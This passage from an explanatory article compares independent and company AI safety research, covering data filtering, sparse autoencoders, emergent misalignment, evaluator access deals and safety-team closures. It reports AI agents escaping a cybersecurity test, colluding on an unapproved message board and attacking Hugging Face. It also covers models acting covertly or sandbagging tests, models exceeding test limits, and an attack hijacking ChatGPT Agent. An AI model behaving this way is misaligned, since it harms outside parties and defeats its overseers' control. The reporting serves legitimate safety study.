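However, filtering leaves a large gap, because the filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when the prompt included the relevant text. No defence the team tried withstood further training combined with text supplied in the prompt. In 2025 the team thought search tools added little to the danger, because a person could do the same search without a model. One team member has since said the paper made filtering look too good, because AI agents can now do much more with what they find. The team also tested only small models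 without chatbot training, using multiple-choice questions on one subject.

### Who did the work

A $476,000 computing contract covered all the training, and the cloud company CoreWeave donated the chips the team used to develop its filter. Of the ten researchers, three came from EleutherAI and seven from UK AISI, including two who also worked at Oxford. Biderman had the original idea, and a fellowship partly funded O'Brien. O'Brien and colleagues presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

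This was outside research, but volunteers contributed to it only indirectly. The team trained its models with GPT-NeoX, copied the design of Pythia, and measured general ability with the LM Evaluation Harness. EleutherAI had built much of that software while most of its members were unpaid.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, an article published with the paper, explains why nobody had done such a study sooner. The cost put off academics and nonprofits. Companies could afford it, but they keep their training methods secret for fear of competitors and copyright suits. Several had mentioned filtering out dangerous material, but none had described exactly what they removed or what difference it made. Some may already have known much of what the paper reports. Anthropic soon released its own filtering study, which reached a broadly similar conclusion.

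### Two discoveries that changed hands

Other findings have passed between outsiders and companies, sometimes more than once. One example is the sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool. Individual units inside a language model are hard to interpret because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things, such as Korean text and academic citations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates the units' activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature has one meaning.

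At the end of 2022, three researchers at Leahy and Black's company, Conjecture, showed that the method worked on artificial data. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied it to EleutherAI's small Pythia language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Most of the team worked through EleutherAI or MATS. Within weeks, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a longer study of the same method on a very small model of its own.

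Companies then moved to models whose internals outsiders could not inspect. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Gao, one of EleutherAI's founders, led the OpenAI study. Google DeepMind helped outsiders catch up by publishing hundreds of trained autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models.

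Both sides also found weaknesses in the method. In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI trained autoencoders on the same model and data from different random starting points. For one large autoencoder, only about 30% of the features matched between runs, so the features it finds depend partly on chance. Two months later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that autoencoders did worse than much simpler tools at recognising harmful requests, and gave the method lower priority.

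In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues, mostly from nonprofits and universities, reported an effect called emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did this about a fifth of the time on a set of questions the team had chosen. The team trained GPT-4o without access to its weights, through a service OpenAI sells for adapting its models. They also found a weaker version of the effect in open-weight models.

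Four months later, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in an open-weight model with half a billion parameters, small enough for a home computer. They had worked through MATS, and Nanda of Google DeepMind was one of their supervisors. In the same month, OpenAI's researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in GPT-4o corresponding to a "toxic persona", and found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. In November, Anthropic reported that a model could become broadly misaligned in a similar way after learning to cheat on realistic training tasks.

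| Finding | Early published work | Independent check | Work on larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Conjecture, then researchers at EleutherAI and MATS | Anthropic, within weeks | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Emergent misalignment | Nonprofits and universities | MATS researchers, on small open models | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Filtering out dangerous biology | EleutherAI and UK AISI | Anthropic | EleutherAI wanted to do this but lacked compute |

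Outside researchers did well when an experiment needed little compute and the idea was unusual. For example, training GPT-4o on bad code did not require a supercomputer, and the unusual idea was to ask it about other subjects afterwards. Companies did most of the work that required access to the internals of a leading model. These are all famous cases, though, so the comparison leaves out findings that nobody picked up. The division between the two sides is also blurred, because Gao and Nanda each appear on both.

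### Questions that need more chips

After Deep Ignorance, EleutherAI and another safety group, Geodesic Research, wanted to learn how well filtering works as models grow. A member of the Deep Ignorance team said a lack of compute had delayed this research.

The number of calculations in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. One of the team's 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 15,600 chip-hours. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would take about a hundred times as many, or 1.56 million chip-hours. That is about 17 months on the 128 chips the team used. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $3.1 million, well above the largest grant from the Alignment Project. The comparison would need at least two such runs, one with the filter and one without.

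Public projects such as OpenEuroLLM may have enough compute for this, but they use it to build European models. Outside researchers therefore lack control over large computers as much as they lack money.

Plenty of other work needs only access to a finished product. In 2025, testers from CAISI, the American government institute, found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. They initially thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a trick that took control of the AI itself. About half of their attempts succeeded, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A successful attacker could have controlled the agent's computer and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI had also tested the product but had evidently missed the flaws.

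Testing a remedy takes much more access than detecting a problem. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research on models that secretly withhold or distort information. The tests covered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but finding out whether training could reduce the problem required retraining OpenAI's o3, whose weights are closed. The retrained version acted covertly in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%. OpenAI cautions that rare but serious failures remained, and that the model may have improved partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

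Assessments by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, show how much open weights matter for independence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 assessments of particular models or groups of models between March 2023 and September 2026. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three involved no company, and all were of open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

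### Terms of entry at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, companies mostly showed outsiders a model shortly before releasing it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as release candidates. At the start of 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still relied on public information. When a company shared more, it could substantially influence when the assessment happened, what it covered and what the assessors published.

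Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their arrangements that autumn, and on quite different terms.

| Outsiders | What they could use | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 | The model on OpenAI's servers, including its unedited reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Information for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
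| METR, at Anthropic from October 2026 | Office space, company hardware and most internal systems | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some staff remarks |

Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. METR may publicly object to a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published, and that Anthropic had become more flexible during the talks.

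Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in it or depend on it financially. It was also in early talks with Hugging Face, and an agreement would let a company central to open development see how a closed developer works. Under the evaluator arrangement, METR has already published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which nobody could have learned from outside.

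OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements it announced in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo's published terms, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, don't let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means.

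Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised OpenAI for not giving assessors access to its internal messages and for letting them talk freely only to approved staff. Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that these conversations matter because employees can point out what an investigator has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

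The company chooses which outside evaluators to admit, and those who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. Researchers who study an open-weight model don't need an invitation, so they don't have this incentive, but they learn nothing about how the model's developer behaves.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's money and in-house safety staff did not prevent the worst known failure of 2026, when its agents got out of a cybersecurity test in July and attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that wants OpenAI's nonprofit to hold the company to account, points out that employees had made decisions at every stage: how to test a model of unknown ability, whether and how to supervise it, and how soon to resume after a partial repair. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents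 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

METR's outside investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation would score them.

Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit did this in six days on site. OpenAI initially allowed them two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a person's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.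 Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but these criticisms come from the investigators.

The outside researchers published an account of a failure inside a company and could say how weak parts of that account were. But they depended on the company for all their access, and with 18 working days between them, they could have read only a small part of the evidence.

Outside testers have also had failures. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the limits of their tests at two of its external testing partners, which had been running them with weaker safeguards to measure their full ability. These incidents weaken the argument that independence alone makes people careful. Most outside groups have never had a model as capable as the one that attacked Hugging Face, so they may have avoided such incidents only because they had weaker models.

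### Which findings others can check

O'Brien and colleagues published their models, code and most of their training data, withholding only the text that the filter had removed. Anyone who doubts that filtering works can attack the models, and EleutherAI invited people to do so. The researchers also reported a failure that a company might well have kept private. They had tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model false biology, but this often made it better at answering the dangerous questions.

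Companies publish a good deal of safety research, but outsiders can seldom repeat the parts that involve closed models. For example, others can build tests similar to those used on o3, but they can't train the same model in the same way and see whether covert behaviour falls. Even the first emergent misalignment experiment on GPT-4o can be repeated only while OpenAI offers that model for further training. Experiments on Turner and Soligo's small models don't depend on a company's permission in this way because the models are open.

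Companies sometimes check one another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. OpenAI called it the first exercise of its kind. Each company had the skill and a good reason to look hard for faults in the other's models, but they tested only finished products, so neither could see how the other had trained its models.

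METR has also reviewed a company's argument for its own safety. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included the danger of its models automating AI research. METR (2026) published its original review, an updated one and a list of the differences, so readers could see how the assessment had changed. The updated review anticipated changes to the public report, and METR expected Anthropic to revise it along those lines. Readers could see much less in June, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the text, but readers can't tell whether the text was changed to get that approval.

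A weak replication is sometimes worse than none. Outside groups vary more in skill than company teams do, and a volunteer who tests a method badly on a small model may conclude that it doesn't work. If the code is published, someone else can at least find the mistake.

### Safety teams that closed

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how quickly a company's plans can change. OpenAI announced it in July 2023 as a four-year effort to align AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining members to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune, the team had never received the computing power it was promised.

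That summer, OpenAI also moved the head of its Preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, to another job and placed the team under a different department. In October 2024 it closed the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for highly capable AI. In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team and given its six or seven members other roles.

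Members of a safety team can go on doing much the same work after the company dissolves it. OpenAI published its studies of covert behaviour and toxic personas a year or more after closing Superalignment. But its researchers lost the promise of compute and a leader whose only job was to argue for long-term safety.

Companies seldom publish the size of their safety teams, and work that one company calls safety may count as product quality at another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had once worked on the safety of highly advanced AI, and that only about 16 remained. His estimate is more than two years old, but if it is right, OpenAI lost nearly as many people from this work as EleutherAI now has on its entire staff.

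Researchers often continue safety work after a company closes their team. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. Miles Brundage, who had led AGI Readiness, went on to found AVERI, the auditing institute, and is the first-named author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. When a company closes a team, its researchers keep their skills but have to leave the unpublished code and results behind, so outsiders can't revive the work as Belrose revived the Tuned Lens.

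Outside groups are no more stable than company safety teams, as EleutherAI's lull in 2022 and the closure of Conjecture show. Some people also leave because they no longer think the work is necessary. A higher salary would not have kept the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso in his AI safety job, for example. He told Transformer that he quit because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research and thought current methods would be enough.

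### A comparison by type of work

None of this shows whether company management or independence is better for safety research, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Suppose a company team of 40 people spends $40 million a year and produces ten useful results, while an outside group of eight spends $2 million and produces one. The company produces twice as many results per person but half as many per dollar. Neither figure isolates the effect of how the groups are organised. The company may have hired better researchers, perhaps from the outside group, and their work may have required a model that nobody else could use.

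Anthropic has compared outside researchers with its own methods almost directly. It pays outsiders who find ways past the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and in February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method that could match their combined results. It built an automated system, compared the system's results with those of bounties held between April and September, and in October declared that it had met the goal, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

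This suggests that a company can now automate a kind of work in which large numbers of outsiders used to have an obvious advantage. But the contest tested Anthropic's own filters, Anthropic judged it, and its staff presumably knew far more about them than the participants did. A fairer test would give both sides the same information, time and computing budget.

The judgements in the next table are therefore about which side is better placed now, given the money and access each has. Most rest on one or two cases.

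| Type of work | Better placed now | Main reason | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability on small models | Neither clearly | Weights are free and experiments are cheap | Early sparse autoencoders |
| Interpretability on leading closed models | Companies | Outsiders don't have the weights | Features in Claude and GPT-4 |
| Finding unexpected behaviour in available models | Outsiders, slightly | More people try unusual ideas | Emergent misalignment |
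| Finding ways past a company's own filters | Companies, perhaps | They can automate the search | Anthropic's contest with its bounties |
| Training experiments on mid-sized models | Funded outsiders | They can publish their data and methods | Deep Ignorance |
| Training experiments on leading models | Companies | They control the models and the chips | Reducing covert behaviour in o3 |
| Safety data for a particular language | Outsiders | They know the language and its users | Bielik Guard |
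| Checking a company's claims about itself | Outsiders with inside access | They have less interest in the answer | METR at Anthropic |
| Maintaining shared tests | Neither reliably | Most users don't pay for upkeep | Inspect Evals |
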